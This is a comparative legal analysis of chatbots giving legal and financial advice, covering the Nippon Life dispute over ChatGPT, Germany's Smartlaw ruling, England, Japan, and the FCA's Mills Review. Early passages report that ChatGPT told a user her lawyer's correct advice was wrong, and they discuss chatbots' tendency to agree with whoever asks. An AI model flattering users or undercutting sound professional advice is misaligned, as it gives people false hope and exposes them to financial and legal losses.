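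Kahana thinks ChatGPT went too far when it told Dela Torre that her lawyer's advice was wrong. In Nippon Life's account, however, ChatGPT first criticised the lawyer's manner, telling her that he had dismissed her perspective and deflected responsibility, and produced legal arguments only later. A control that blocked legal conclusions might have stopped the motion, but it could easily have missed her question about gaslighting, which looks like a request for emotional support.

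A narrower design claim, based on chatbots' tendency to agree with the person asking, seems more promising. Kahana's follow-up cites research by Myra Cheng and others on this tendency. A reasonable alternative design would be a chatbot that tells users when a lawyer's answer is probably right. It could have explained what "with prejudice" means and suggested a second lawyer. That would have been more useful to Dela Torre than a refusal, and much less of a burden on everyone else who asks about the law.

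### What could a misled user claim?

Nippon is the opponent of the person who used ChatGPT, and its interests differ from hers. Nippon's complaint is that ChatGPT made her too productive, but she might object to being given false hope. If Nippon wins, it receives the money and she loses ChatGPT's help.

Dela Torre herself would have a weak case against OpenAI. Her lawyer had given her the correct answer in writing, so a court might well find it unreasonable that she relied on the chatbot's answer instead. ChatGPT also did not cause her to lose a good claim, because the settlement had already ended it. She could claim for little beyond wasted time, court costs and the loss of the lawyers she dismissed.

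Someone with a live claim would have a stronger case. Suppose a woman in Illinois is hurt in a car accident and has a claim worth $40,000. She asks a chatbot how long she has to sue. It answers five years, which is the time limit for damage to her car, but she has only two years to sue over her injuries. She waits three years and loses her right to sue over them.

A lawyer who made that mistake would probably have to compensate her. In *Togstad v. Vesely* (1980), a lawyer told a woman that she had no case over her husband's medical treatment, and the deadline to sue passed before she consulted anyone else. Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld her malpractice claim although she had never formally hired him. Pierga applies the test from that case to ChatGPT and concludes that a human in its place would probably have practised law unlawfully. But *Togstad* addressed when a lawyer owes someone a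 duty and did not define unauthorized practice. Its test also requires advice "from an attorney", and a chatbot's provider is not an attorney.

The woman would therefore probably sue for negligent misrepresentation. Her loss is purely financial, since the accident caused her injuries and the chatbot caused only the loss of her claim. Illinois makes an exception to its economic loss rule for businesses that supply information to guide others in their business transactions. OpenAI arguably supplies information, but her injury claim does not look like a business transaction. She would also have to prove that she would have won the case she never brought. A claim under the Attorney Act would face the same doubts about damages as Nippon's, and even under a law like Missouri's she would recover nothing if the chatbot was free.

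Users can lose confidentiality as well as money. On 10 February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that no legal privilege protected documents a criminal defendant created with Claude. On the same day a magistrate judge in Michigan protected a self-represented woman's ChatGPT material in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, treating it as her own preparation for trial. Kahana considers Dela Torre's position closer to the New York defendant's. That is plausible for the letter she uploaded while she still had lawyers, but once she represented herself, her position seems much closer to that of the woman in Michigan.

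### AI and people without lawyers

Dela Torre filed an unusually large number of documents, but many people who represent themselves use AI. Kalish cites two studies that found AI-flagged writing in over 18 per cent of such people's filings, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. Forrest and Caravello, in *Containment and Counsel*, a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss, say the share was measured by searching complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, for signs of AI. They put it at almost zero in 2019, before such tools were widely available.

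That starting point makes the increase more credible, because a detector that mistook stiff legal prose for AI would have flagged many complaints in 2019 too. But a detector examines style, so it misses people who rewrite a chatbot's answer in their own words, and it can't distinguish a sound claim polished with AI from one the AI was asked to invent. A count of complaints would also miss nearly everything Nippon objects to, since most of Dela Torre's papers were motions and requests in cases already open. Above all, the share of AI writing can't be used to tell whether these litigants now win more often or just file more.

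The argument for letting people without lawyers use AI is that most have no alternative. According to Pierga, they filed half of all new cases in the federal appeals courts in 2025. Jonah Perlin, a Georgetown law professor whom Pierga interviewed, points out that litigants have long copied from books of legal forms. AI can help them put arguments in the form a court requires, but it can also make a false argument look convincing to someone who cannot check it.

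Courts already have ways to respond. A Michigan litigant had to pay $2,900 for AI errors, and a Missouri appeals court imposed a $10,000 penalty for a frivolous appeal with invented cases. In January 2026 the federal appeals court that covers Illinois chose not to punish a man suspected of the same thing, but reminded people without lawyers that "accuracy and honesty matter". Some courts now offer their own chatbots, and Alaska's court system has worked with a technology company on one for people who represent themselves.

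These penalties do not repay an opponent who has spent $300,000 answering hopeless motions, and Product Law Perspective calls leniency a subsidy for abuse, funded by defendants. Nippon may be able to prove a real loss, but the order it wants against OpenAI would also affect people with good claims, such as a tenant trying to recover a deposit. Forrest and Caravello note that landlords and creditors can use the same tools to file more cases. The tenant could lose ChatGPT's help while the landlord's lawyer kept it, because licensed lawyers may use AI in their work.

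## Germany's Smartlaw ruling and how countries define legal advice

Whether a chatbot's advice to a tenant counts as practicing law depends on where the tenant lives. Illinois courts treat advice on any legal matter as practicing law, while in England almost anyone may give legal advice. Germany also restricts legal advice, but its highest civil court has allowed a publisher to sell Smartlaw, software that turns a customer's answers into a contract.

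### Forty questions and a contract

The publisher Wolters Kluwer offered a contract generator called Smartlaw on its website, by subscription or for a single purchase. Customers answered questions, mostly by choosing from a list, and the software assembled a draft from clauses that the publisher had prepared with lawyers. A graphic designer's contract took nearly 40 steps. Explanations of legal terms appeared beside the questions, and some documents came with tips on using them safely.

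The Hamburg bar association sued to stop Wolters Kluwer from offering Smartlaw. Germany's Legal Services Act (Rechtsdienstleistungsgesetz, or RDG) allows out-of-court legal services only if a statute permits them, and no statute permitted Wolters Kluwer to provide them. The bar also objected to the advertising. According to *The German Legal Services Act and the Smartlaw Case* (Meyer and Luz Barreiros, 2025), the website promised documents "in lawyer quality" and called the service "cheaper and faster than a lawyer". A legal notice elsewhere on the site said that the publisher was not allowed to give legal advice.

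Wolters Kluwer lost on both points in the first court. It appealed but later dropped the advertising part of its appeal, so the ban on those slogans stood and the higher courts ruled only on the generator.

### Why three courts disagreed

Section 2(1) of the RDG defines a legal service as any activity in someone else's specific matter that requires a legal examination of the individual case.

In October 2019 the Regional Court of Cologne found all four. It compared Smartlaw to a telephone hotline whose staff read out the same questions and then sold the caller a finished contract. Most people would agree that such a hotline handled the caller's own case, and the judges saw no reason to treat software differently. The publisher had done the legal analysis earlier, when it wrote the program.

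The Higher Regional Court of Cologne reversed this in June 2020. It thought an activity required a human being, or at least something that reasons along with the customer, and that a program following fixed yes-or-no branches was neither. In its view, the publisher had only written and supplied a tool, which the customer used to deal with their own affairs, as they might use a book of forms.

The Federal Court of Justice agreed with the result but not much of the reasoning. In its Smartlaw judgment of 9 September 2021, it held that the publisher's activity included generating each contract, because the technical means do not matter and the customer was paying for a finished document. It also held that the contract was somebody else's matter, because it mainly served the customer's economic interests. The Hamm court later relied on the first holding in the clinic case.

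The bar lost because the court found that the software did not handle a concrete matter. A concrete matter requires a real question about actual facts from a particular person seeking advice, but Wolters Kluwer had written its clauses in advance for imaginary customers. A real customer's answers only called up text that the publisher had already assigned to those answers. The program could not ask follow-up questions, and the customer could not add unusual circumstances that would change the clauses. The judges saw no essential difference between the program and a detailed book of forms. The Missouri judge in the LegalZoom case had taken the opposite view of similar software.

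The court added that customers could see how the generator worked and did not expect anyone to examine their case. It refused to consider the advertising because this claim concerned the business model itself. The city's bar association, the Hanseatische Rechtsanwaltskammer Hamburg, was unconvinced, and its press statement on the day of the ruling, *Urteil des BGH zum Smartlaw-Vertragsgenerator* (2021), still described the contracts as tailored to individual needs.

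The Higher Regional Court wanted to limit the RDG to clear cases of legal services. Meyer and Luz Barreiros report that the Federal Court wanted this too, but that court expressly rejected a narrow reading of the definition. Smartlaw is therefore less helpful to chatbot providers than its outcome suggests.

### A tenant uploads her letters

Suppose a tenant in a German city with a housing shortage pays €900 a month, and her rent has not changed for three years. Her landlord asks for €1,050, which is in line with local rents. The law usually caps increases in such cities at 15 per cent over three years, so the most he can demand is €1,035. The tenant uploads her tenancy agreement and his letters to a general-purpose chatbot. It asks when the rent last went up, tells her the cap is 20 per cent and drafts a reply accepting the increase. She sends it. Under German case law her consent generally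 binds her even if the landlord had no right to the full amount, so she pays €540 too much over the next three years.

Almost none of the facts that made Smartlaw lawful are present here. The tenant has described a real dispute, the chatbot has asked a follow-up question, and nobody wrote the reply in advance for a hypothetical tenant. The matter is also the tenant's own, and on the Federal Court's reasoning the provider's activity includes generating the answer. If she had only asked how much German landlords can raise the rent, the answer would have been general information. The same chatbot can therefore be lawful in one conversation and unlawful in the next, because the Federal Court assesses each service individually rather than the business as a whole.

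The remaining question is whether there is a legal examination, which the Federal Court did not need to decide in Smartlaw. Meyer and Luz Barreiros describe a legal examination as applying the law to facts in more than a schematic way. An answer that is obvious to a layperson does not qualify, but the person's request for legal help can count in favour of an examination. Choosing between two caps and checking a landlord's letter against the right one seems to meet this standard.

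The RDG's definition covers an activity that requires a legal examination, so a provider probably could not avoid it by arguing that a language model only predicts words and examines nothing. That argument is stronger for a language model than it was for Smartlaw's fixed branches, since nobody can point to a rule in the model that links this city to the 15 per cent cap. But a human adviser who guessed the answer without consulting the Civil Code would still be subject to the RDG, and it would be strange to treat software differently.

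The provider's other argument is that its users know they are talking to a machine and have read a disclaimer. User expectations mattered in Smartlaw, but the court inferred them from a questionnaire whose workings users could see. A chatbot that quotes the tenant's own lease gives a very different impression. Offering the answer for free would not help the provider much either. The RDG lets anyone give free legal help to family, neighbours and similarly close contacts, but a qualified person must provide or guide free help to anyone else.

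The case for permitting chatbots is stronger as policy than as a reading of the statute. Meyer and Luz Barreiros doubt that reserving Smartlaw for lawyers would have protected anyone, since nobody had complained about the quality of its contracts. They suggest setting requirements for the software instead of restricting who may sell it. A lawyer would also cost the tenant more than the €15 a month at stake, although she could join a tenants' association, which the RDG allows to advise its members. The weakness in this argument is that the chatbot gave the tenant a poor answer.

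Under the law's current wording, a chatbot that answers questions about a user's own documents probably provides a legal service. Meyer and Luz Barreiros leave open whether ChatGPT does, and no German court seems to have decided the question by early December 2026.

### Competing proposals for the German law

Industry and consumer groups want to change the RDG in opposite directions. In *Neuordnung aufsichtsrechtlicher Verfahren und Liberalisierung des Rechtsdienstleistungsrechts* (2026), a June entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, Legal Tech Verband Deutschland asks for a clarification that AI-supported and automated systems are not unauthorised legal advice. The association represents legal technology companies, which would benefit directly. In *Evaluierung Legal Tech Gesetz* (2025), the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) calls for a separate licence for legal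 technology, with professional duties.

The consumer federation's proposal would fill a gap. Companies can register under the RDG to collect debts or to advise on pensions or foreign law, but no category fits a chatbot that explains tenancy law. A finding that the chatbot provides a legal service would therefore effectively ban it, unless the provider handed the task to lawyers. The industry's proposal would remove that risk for providers without giving tenants anything in return.

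In 2026, parliament was considering a government bill to amend the RDG, and the industry association has lobbied on it. But the bill mainly concerns the supervision of lawyers, tax advisers and similar professions. At a committee hearing on 22 April, the chair's summary mentioned winding up law firms, old notarial deeds and unspecified tightening of the RDG, but not AI (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 35*, 2026).

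Lawyers may use the same chatbots. *Hinweise zum Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz (KI)* (Remmertz, 2026), the federal bar's guide for lawyers, lists checking AI output themselves among their professional duties. A tenant who asks the chatbot directly gets an answer that no lawyer has checked.

### What a breach would be worth

If the chatbot's answer broke the RDG, the contract to provide it would be void under section 134 of the German Civil Code. According to Meyer and Luz Barreiros, an unauthorised adviser must then compensate the person for all losses caused by the wrong advice. The outcome is less clear for a subscription that also covers recipes and translations, because a court might hesitate to treat the whole contract as void over one conversation about rent.

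The tenant may also have a claim in tort. German negligence law normally protects health, property and similar interests but not money as such, so she could not ordinarily recover her €540, which is pure economic loss. Section 823(2) of the Civil Code makes an exception when someone culpably breaks a statute meant to protect others. The RDG's stated purpose is to protect people seeking legal help against unqualified services, and German lawyers generally accept that it is such a statute. If so, the tenant would not have to show that the provider had assumed responsibility towards her, which is the main difficulty in England.

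She would still have to prove that the provider was at fault and that she would otherwise have refused the increase. The provider could argue that it had no reason to think the RDG covered chatbots before any court had ruled on the question. German courts rarely excuse mistakes about the law, but they might be more open to excusing this one. The tenant's case also depends on the RDG applying to the provider, which may be based abroad.

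A bar association or competitor is more likely than a tenant to bring the first case, because either can seek an injunction without having lost money. Offering or advertising an unauthorised legal service is itself unlawful, so they would not need to find a user who was given a wrong answer.

### England: anyone may advise

The Legal Services Act 2007 takes almost the opposite approach. It reserves six activities for authorised people: appearing in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain property documents, preparing probate papers, notarial work and administering oaths. Doing any of these without authorisation is a crime. Anyone may do other legal work, including for a fee, as long as they do not pretend to be a solicitor or barrister. Separate laws regulate a few subjects, such as immigration advice.

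The list does not include advice about a rent increase. It also leaves out most help with a court case, because the Court of Appeal held in *Agassi v Robinson* (2005), a dispute over the tennis player Andre Agassi's legal costs, that advising someone on litigation is not the same as conducting it. A chatbot can therefore lawfully read an English tenant's lease and tell her what to write to her landlord, however closely it examines her case.

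This freedom leaves users with less protection. Since May 2026, most private tenants in England who want to challenge a proposed rent increase must apply to a tribunal before the increase takes effect. If a solicitor's firm wrongly told a tenant that she had three more months to apply, she could complain to the Legal Ombudsman, a free service that can order up to £50,000 in compensation without a court case. The firm would have to carry insurance of at least £2 million per claim, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) could discipline it. If a chatbot made the same mistake, the ombudsman could not take her complaint, the provider would not need professional insurance, and she would have no legal services regulator to report it to.

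The tenant also could not base a claim on the provider's lack of a licence, because English law lets it give the answer without one. She would have to rely on contract, consumer law or negligence instead, whereas German law might prohibit the answer and make the provider liable for it.

### Garfield, a law firm built around AI

An English AI company can choose to become regulated, and must do so to conduct litigation. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, which it described as the first law firm to provide legal services entirely through AI. A former commercial litigator and a physicist founded the firm to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Its system can write a polite payment reminder, which cost £2 at launch, and guide the client through the small claims process up to trial.

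The SRA looked at how Garfield would check quality, keep information confidential, avoid conflicts of interest and deal with invented output. The system does not propose case law because the regulator considered the risk of errors there high. It also takes no step without the client's approval. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm carries the same compulsory insurance as other firms.

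If Garfield sends a claim to the wrong company, the client can hold a solicitor responsible, and an insurer can pay. But the firm is a poor model for ChatGPT because it does only one kind of work under one set of court rules. No solicitor could supervise answers about every area of law for millions of users, and English law does not require such supervision.

The result is a little odd because a business that uses Garfield to chase a £300 unpaid invoice has more protection than a tenant who asks a general-purpose chatbot whether she must leave her home.

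### Japan: payment and an existing dispute

Article 72 of Japan's Attorney Act forbids non-lawyers from handling legal affairs in legal cases as a business and for payment. Offenders face up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 3 million yen. In June 2022 the Ministry of Justice replied to a Japanese legal technology company that a planned AI contract review service might break this rule, which alarmed the country's legal technology companies.

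The ministry published guidance on AI contract tools in August 2023. A service is lawful if any one of three elements is missing:

- **Payment.** A free service is normally outside the ban, unless it is really a way of earning money from a linked paid service.
- **A legal case.** Drafting an ordinary business contract usually does not involve one, but drafting a settlement after a dispute has begun may.
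- **Legal affairs.** Picking clauses from templates according to a user's choices is generally allowed. A tool that gives a legal assessment of the user's particular circumstances may go too far.

Even a service with all three elements is lawful if a lawyer uses it as an aid and personally checks and corrects the result. Smartlaw would probably have been lawful in Japan too, since its customers had no dispute and its clauses were templates. The tenant's chatbot seems much more likely to be unlawful if she pays for it, because she and her landlord already disagree and the answer depends on her own documents. The guidance does not bind the courts, and the ministry wrote it for contract tools, not general-purpose chatbots.

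Payment is a strange basis for protecting users, since a wrong answer harms a tenant equally whether or not she has a subscription. But limiting the rules to paid services exempts friends and volunteers, whom a ban on all legal help would also cover.

### One rent question, four answers

The table assumes that a tenant uploads her lease and her landlord's letter to a general-purpose chatbot, asks whether she can challenge a rent increase, and loses money by following a wrong answer.

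| Place | Is the answer work for licensed people only? | What could change that | What a breach of the licensing rules offers the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Probably, but no court seems to have decided it | A question about tenancy law in general, without her documents | A void contract and a good argument for damages, if the provider was at fault |
| England | No | The provider starts to conduct her case in court | Nothing, because there is no breach |
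| Japan | Possibly, if she pays for the chatbot | A free service with no link to a paid one, or a lawyer who checks the answer | The contract may be void; damages need a separate claim |
| Illinois | Probably, on the courts' broad definition, if a company can practise law through software | A court treats the chatbot as a self-help tool | Doubtful, because the licensing law may give her no right to damages |

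## Financial advice from chatbots that no regulator has authorised

England lets almost anyone give legal advice, but Britain makes it a crime to run an investment advice business without authorisation. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, still does not regulate general-purpose chatbots when people ask them about pensions or funds. In July 2026 one of its executive directors urged it to reconsider that position.

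### Personal answers outside the perimeter

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to study how AI might change personal finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published on 6 July, reports that about 26 per cent of consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, while only about 9 per cent use traditional regulated advice. Consumers who trust these tools may not act on their answers, but chatbots could reach many people who never see an adviser.

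In Britain, any business that carries on a regulated activity needs authorisation, whether it is a bank, a technology company or even a dentist (Mills's example). Mills considers this activity-based approach broadly sound, but finds it under strain from chatbots that tailor suggestions to one person's income, debts and family. Regulated firms told the review that they could not offer similar personal support without taking on the full duties of an adviser. A company with no financial licence can therefore give a more personal answer than a bank can.

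Mills proposed that the FCA review how people use general-purpose chatbots for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm results. Mills did not recommend extending the perimeter immediately, as the law firm Skadden stresses in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). After the review, the FCA would amend its guidance, recommend a change in the law to the government or leave things as they are, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*. Mills wanted this finished within three to six months, by 6 January 2027 at the latest.

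By early December 2026 the FCA did not seem to have announced the start of this perimeter review, let alone its findings. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that in October the FCA was working six of Mills's seven recommendations into its existing work, but does not identify the six. Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said that month that the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). If that remains its position, new guidance is much more likely than a wider perimeter.

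### Who believes they are protected

Many people overestimate their protection. According to the FCA, Yonder Consulting surveyed more than 5,000 people with an everyday bank account for the Mills Review in April 2026, using quotas to match the country's consumers on age, region and other characteristics. EconoTimes reports that only 40 per cent correctly answered that there was no formal route to recourse in a scenario involving advice about investment options from a general-purpose AI tool.

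On 24 July, the FCA used the online platform Attest to survey 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who either owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 44 per cent mistakenly believed that "AI-generated financial information is regulated". Thirty-two per cent, possibly including many of the same people, wrongly expected compensation from an official scheme if AI advice went wrong.

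These figures describe young people interested in investing, not the whole British public. The wording is also ambiguous, because FCA rules do apply to information that an authorised bank generates with AI, and some respondents may have been thinking of their bank. The April scenario specifies a general-purpose tool, so it is better evidence that people misunderstand their position. However, the 60 per cent who did not give the right answer may include some who simply did not know.

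In the July survey, 73 per cent of respondents knew that AI can give inaccurate information, so most young investors would learn little from a notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes". Such a notice also leaves out that they might get no compensation for a mistake. In an October speech, the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, asked providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". These would be more useful if they warned users about the possible lack of compensation, but they could also help providers dispute reliance in court.

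### How British law defines investment advice

Suppose a father in Leeds asks a general-purpose chatbot, "I have £16,000 and two children, which fund should I buy?" It answers that his children are young enough for him to wait out any falls in the market, and recommends a named technology fund. He invests the whole sum. Two years later he needs the money for urgent house repairs and sells his investment for £12,000.

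The general prohibition in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 bars anyone from carrying on a regulated activity in the United Kingdom without authorisation or an exemption. Offenders can go to prison for up to two years. Whether a chatbot's provider has broken this rule depends on the content of the chatbot's answer and the nature of the provider's business.

Investment advice is a regulated activity if it concerns the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. A statement that shares usually return more than cash over 20 years is too general to count, and a list of a fund's charges is only information. The chatbot went further when it told the father to buy a named fund.

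Such advice can also count as a personal recommendation, for instance if the adviser bases it on the client's circumstances. Since 2018, most authorised firms have needed permission to advise on investments only if they make personal recommendations. This concession does not cover unauthorised companies, which can need authorisation just to advise on the merits of a named fund. An unauthorised provider would therefore gain little by arguing that its chatbot had not really considered the father's children.

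The provider would do better to argue that it is not in the business of giving investment advice. The prohibition covers only activities that someone carries on by way of business, which Mills describes as continuously and for commercial purposes. The test for investment advice is narrower, because the company must be in the business of giving such advice. The provider could say that it sells a general-purpose tool and that fund recommendations are a tiny part of its output. But a tiny share of a very large number of conversations may still amount to more investment advice than any human firm gives.

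The law also excludes advice in newspapers and regularly updated information services if their principal purpose is not to advise on investments or lead people to buy them. A general-purpose chatbot meets that condition, but the exclusion is much better suited to a market report that every subscriber can read than to an answer written for one person.

Software can give investment advice. In *Re Market Wizard Systems* (1998), the High Court wound up a company that sold a program that signalled when to buy and sell options. The judge held that these signals were investment advice, even though no employee had chosen them for an individual customer. However, the program had no other use, so the case does not resolve the argument about general-purpose tools.

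Since April 2026, authorised firms have been able to offer targeted support, a cheaper alternative to full advice on pensions and investments. A firm with the right permission can suggest a product to a group of customers with similar characteristics. For example, a bank might tell people with more than £10,000 in cash and no debts that customers like them could consider a particular fund. The suggestion has to suit the group, but the firm does not need to assess each customer fully. A chatbot provider would need authorisation to offer targeted support.

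### A chatbot for everything and a tool for advice

The FCA distinguishes tools by purpose. In the notes to its July survey, it says general-purpose tools respond to all sorts of prompts but "aren't set up to help consumers with financial advice". A tool a company deploys specifically to give such advice would probably need authorisation.

The distinction is clear in extreme cases. A company that launches a chatbot called Pension Planner, asks every user about their income and recommends funds can hardly claim to offer a general-purpose tool. The provider of a homework assistant does not become a financial adviser because a user asks it about pensions once.

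But the FCA's view fits awkwardly with a perimeter based on activities. The father could receive the same recommendation from both tools, and only one provider would have broken the law. Gareth Fatchett, a solicitor who writes for the advisers' trade press, disputes the FCA's view in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026). He argues that it "deserves serious scrutiny", but concedes that there are "genuine legal complications". The business test seems the most serious of these. It gives the FCA's position a respectable basis, but no court appears to have confirmed that the test protects a provider whose chatbot recommends named funds every day.

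The distinction will also become harder to apply as general-purpose chatbots gain financial features. A provider that adds a retirement planner to its chatbot has set up part of the product for financial decisions, even if most users never open it. The FCA seems aware of this. One of its board members said in October that the boundary between regulated and unregulated AI advice was becoming blurred, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026).

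### What the father loses without an authorised adviser

If a human adviser at an authorised firm had recommended the same fund, the father could complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and reasonable and can make binding awards of more than £400,000. Advisers must check whether a client might need the money soon and whether they could afford a loss. The chatbot apparently checked neither.

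The ombudsman usually tries to put customers in the position they would have been in with suitable advice. If a competent adviser would have told the father to keep his money in a savings account at 4 per cent, the father would have had about £17,306 after two years. His loss would then be about £5,306, made up of the £4,000 fall in the fund and £1,306 in missed interest.

If the firm had gone out of business, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme could pay the claim, up to £85,000 for investments. He would still have to show that the advice was unsuitable, because the scheme does not cover losses caused only by falling markets. While the firm was solvent, he could also sue it without proving a duty of care at common law, because the 2000 Act gives private individuals a right of action when an authorised firm breaks certain FCA rules, including those on suitability.

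He has none of these protections against the chatbot's provider. The ombudsman, the compensation scheme and the right to sue over breaches of the FCA's rules apply to authorised firms. He would have to rely on contract and consumer law, or on negligence, where it is difficult to show that a provider took responsibility for an automated answer.

If a court rules that a chatbot's provider gave unauthorised advice, a customer who followed it may be able to undo a resulting contract with an authorised firm. The UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 sometimes allows this when an unauthorised adviser led the customer to make the contract. In *Adams v Options* (2021), an unauthorised broker persuaded a lorry driver to move his pension into a scheme that invested in storage units. The Court of Appeal let him recover his money from the authorised company that ran the pension scheme, although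 that company had given him no advice.

The father might make the same argument against the investment platform where he bought the fund. His case would be weaker, because the court can uphold such a contract if the authorised firm did not know about the unlawful advice and it would be fair to do so. The pension company in *Adams* dealt regularly with the broker who sent it clients, but the platform may not know that its customer consulted a chatbot. Still, a decision to treat chatbot answers as unauthorised advice could lead to claims against firms that had no part in producing those answers.

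### The same question in the EU, the United States and Australia

Other countries also license investment advice, but the fact that decides the father's case differs.

The European Union's main law on investment services, MiFID II, defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about transactions in financial instruments. The recommendation must be presented as suitable for the person or take account of their circumstances, and one made only to the general public does not count. The chatbot connected the technology fund to the age of the father's children, so its answer looks like a personal recommendation. A list of popular funds that made no reference to him would not meet the definition.

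The provider could also argue that it is exempt under MiFID II, which exempts people who give investment advice in the course of a different professional activity, as long as nobody pays specifically for the advice. A general subscription is not a specific payment for investment advice. But the exemption seems to have been written for professionals such as accountants and lawyers, and a court might not extend it to a technology company whose chatbot recommends funds to anyone who asks.

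In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about securities, which normally include funds. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Act, has long interpreted "compensation" broadly, and its staff consider that a person who gives specific advice on more than rare occasions can be in the business of advising. A paid chatbot might meet both requirements even if it is not called an adviser.

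The US Investment Advisers Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications with a general and regular circulation from its definition of an investment adviser. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to Christopher Lowe, who kept publishing investment newsletters after the SEC revoked his firm's registration following his criminal convictions. The newsletters discussed particular shares, but every subscriber received the same text. The Court reasoned that Congress wanted to regulate personal relationships between advisers and clients, not impersonal commentary.

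The chatbot's reply to the father is personal, unlike Lowe's newsletters, because it responds to his savings and family and goes to no other subscriber. Its provider would therefore struggle to rely on *Lowe*, although the provider of a chatbot that sent all its users the same weekly market summary could. An American user who won this point would still not recover much money. In *Transamerica v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients can cancel an unlawful advisory contract and recover what they paid for the advice, but cannot sue for damages under the Act. A user might therefore get back a $20 subscription fee but none of the investment loss.

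Australia's definition is the widest. Under its Corporations Act, financial product advice includes a recommendation intended to influence a decision about a particular product or class of products. It becomes personal advice if the provider has considered at least one of the person's objectives, financial situation or needs, or if a reasonable person might expect the provider to have done so. A court can apply the second test without deciding whether software can consider anything. Someone who mentions their two children to a chatbot and gets an answer about them could reasonably expect the provider to have taken them into account.

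Disclaimers may not prevent this result. In *Westpac v ASIC* (2021), the bank's staff had phoned customers and encouraged them to move their retirement savings into Westpac accounts. The staff told customers that the advice was general, but Australia's High Court held that it was personal because customers could reasonably expect the bank to have considered their situation. A chatbot provider could reply that nobody expects this of a general-purpose tool, but that argument is less convincing when the chatbot remembers users' earlier conversations. In Australia, a company normally needs a licence to give even general advice as a business.

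| Place | Fact on which the case turns | "A global index fund suits many parents" | "With young children, buy this named fund" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Whether the answer recommends a particular fund, and whether the provider is in the business of advising | Too general to be regulated | Regulated if the business test is met; the FCA treats general-purpose chatbots as outside |
| European Union | Whether the recommendation is linked to this person | Not investment advice | Probably investment advice, unless an exemption applies |
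| United States | Whether the advice is personal or the same for every reader | Could count if it responds to his situation, since advice on a category of securities can be enough | Probably outside the publisher exclusion; the provider must also receive compensation |
| Australia | Whether a reasonable person might expect the provider to have considered his situation | Probably advice, because a class of products is enough | Probably personal advice |

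The table covers only the definitions. Whether a regulator in one country can enforce them against a provider in another is a separate problem.

### Authorised firms answer for their software

The position is much simpler if the father's bank gives him the recommendation through its own app, because the bank is authorised and owes him the duties that follow, whoever built the model. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA holds firms responsible for both the AI systems they build and those they buy. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) notes that senior managers can also be answerable for failures in the areas they run.

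EU rules under MiFID II explicitly state that using an automated system does not reduce a firm's responsibility for assessing suitability, and Britain kept that rule after Brexit. A bank could not answer the father's complaint by showing that the model had behaved unpredictably.

The father's complaint would succeed because the app did not ask when he might need the money, a failure that would be just as serious in a human adviser. A wrong forecast alone would not entitle him to compensation, because the fund could have been suitable when the bank recommended it and still lost value.

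A software fault can cost an authorised firm money, as happened to Betterment, an American robo-adviser (a company that uses software to manage clients' investments with little human involvement). Its software automatically sold investments that had fallen in value so that the losses would reduce clients' tax bills, a practice called tax-loss harvesting. In April 2023 the SEC found that Betterment had changed how often the software looked for such losses without properly telling clients, and that coding errors had prevented it from harvesting losses for some clients. The problems affected more than 25,000 accounts and cost clients about $4 million in potential tax benefits between 2016 and 2019.

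Betterment agreed to pay $9 million for affected clients without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The case rested mainly on misleading statements and poor compliance, so it does not establish that an adviser is liable for every bug. The software also did not use a language model. But the clients had lost only money, and they did not need to prove a duty of care or identify the faulty code. They benefited because Betterment was registered with a regulator that could investigate its systems and order it to pay. The SEC has also acted against firms for a different kind of misconduct, exaggerating their use of AI.

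### When a chatbot can see or move the money

A chatbot that relies only on what the father types may not take his overdraft into account. Linking it to his bank account could supply that information, and companies have begun to connect chatbots with financial services. In November 2025 Intuit, the American company behind TurboTax and Credit Karma, announced an agreement with OpenAI to offer its apps inside ChatGPT, where they could use customers' financial data with permission.

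The licence for a financial chatbot service may belong to the app company or another partner rather than the chatbot's provider, and it may cover less than the customer assumes. In Britain, a company that collects data from people's bank accounts generally needs Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) registration or authorisation for account information services. That permission lets the company show customers their balances in one place but does not let it recommend a fund. A customer who sees a registration number in the app could easily conclude that the FCA also regulates the advice.

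The FCA addressed these products in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), its 24 November guidance on AI agents, which are systems that can take actions for a user. Albu reports that the FCA was talking to companies that want to offer personal agents to British consumers. It warned them that calling themselves technology providers does not remove the need for authorisation. Activities that may require authorisation include payment services, credit broking and financial advice. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that an app that at first only presents information can also come under FCA regulation as its owner adds functions.

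If the father told an agent to choose a fund and buy it, the provider would find it harder to stay outside the regulatory perimeter. Arranging investment deals is itself a regulated activity, so the case would no longer depend only on whether the agent gave advice. The provider could still use an authorised broker to make the purchase, and the two companies might then disagree about which had caused the loss. The FCA has told firms to consider whether they should accept payments from AI agents at all and what liability they would take on. It also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint", in which technology providers, financial firms and policymakers will work on these questions together.

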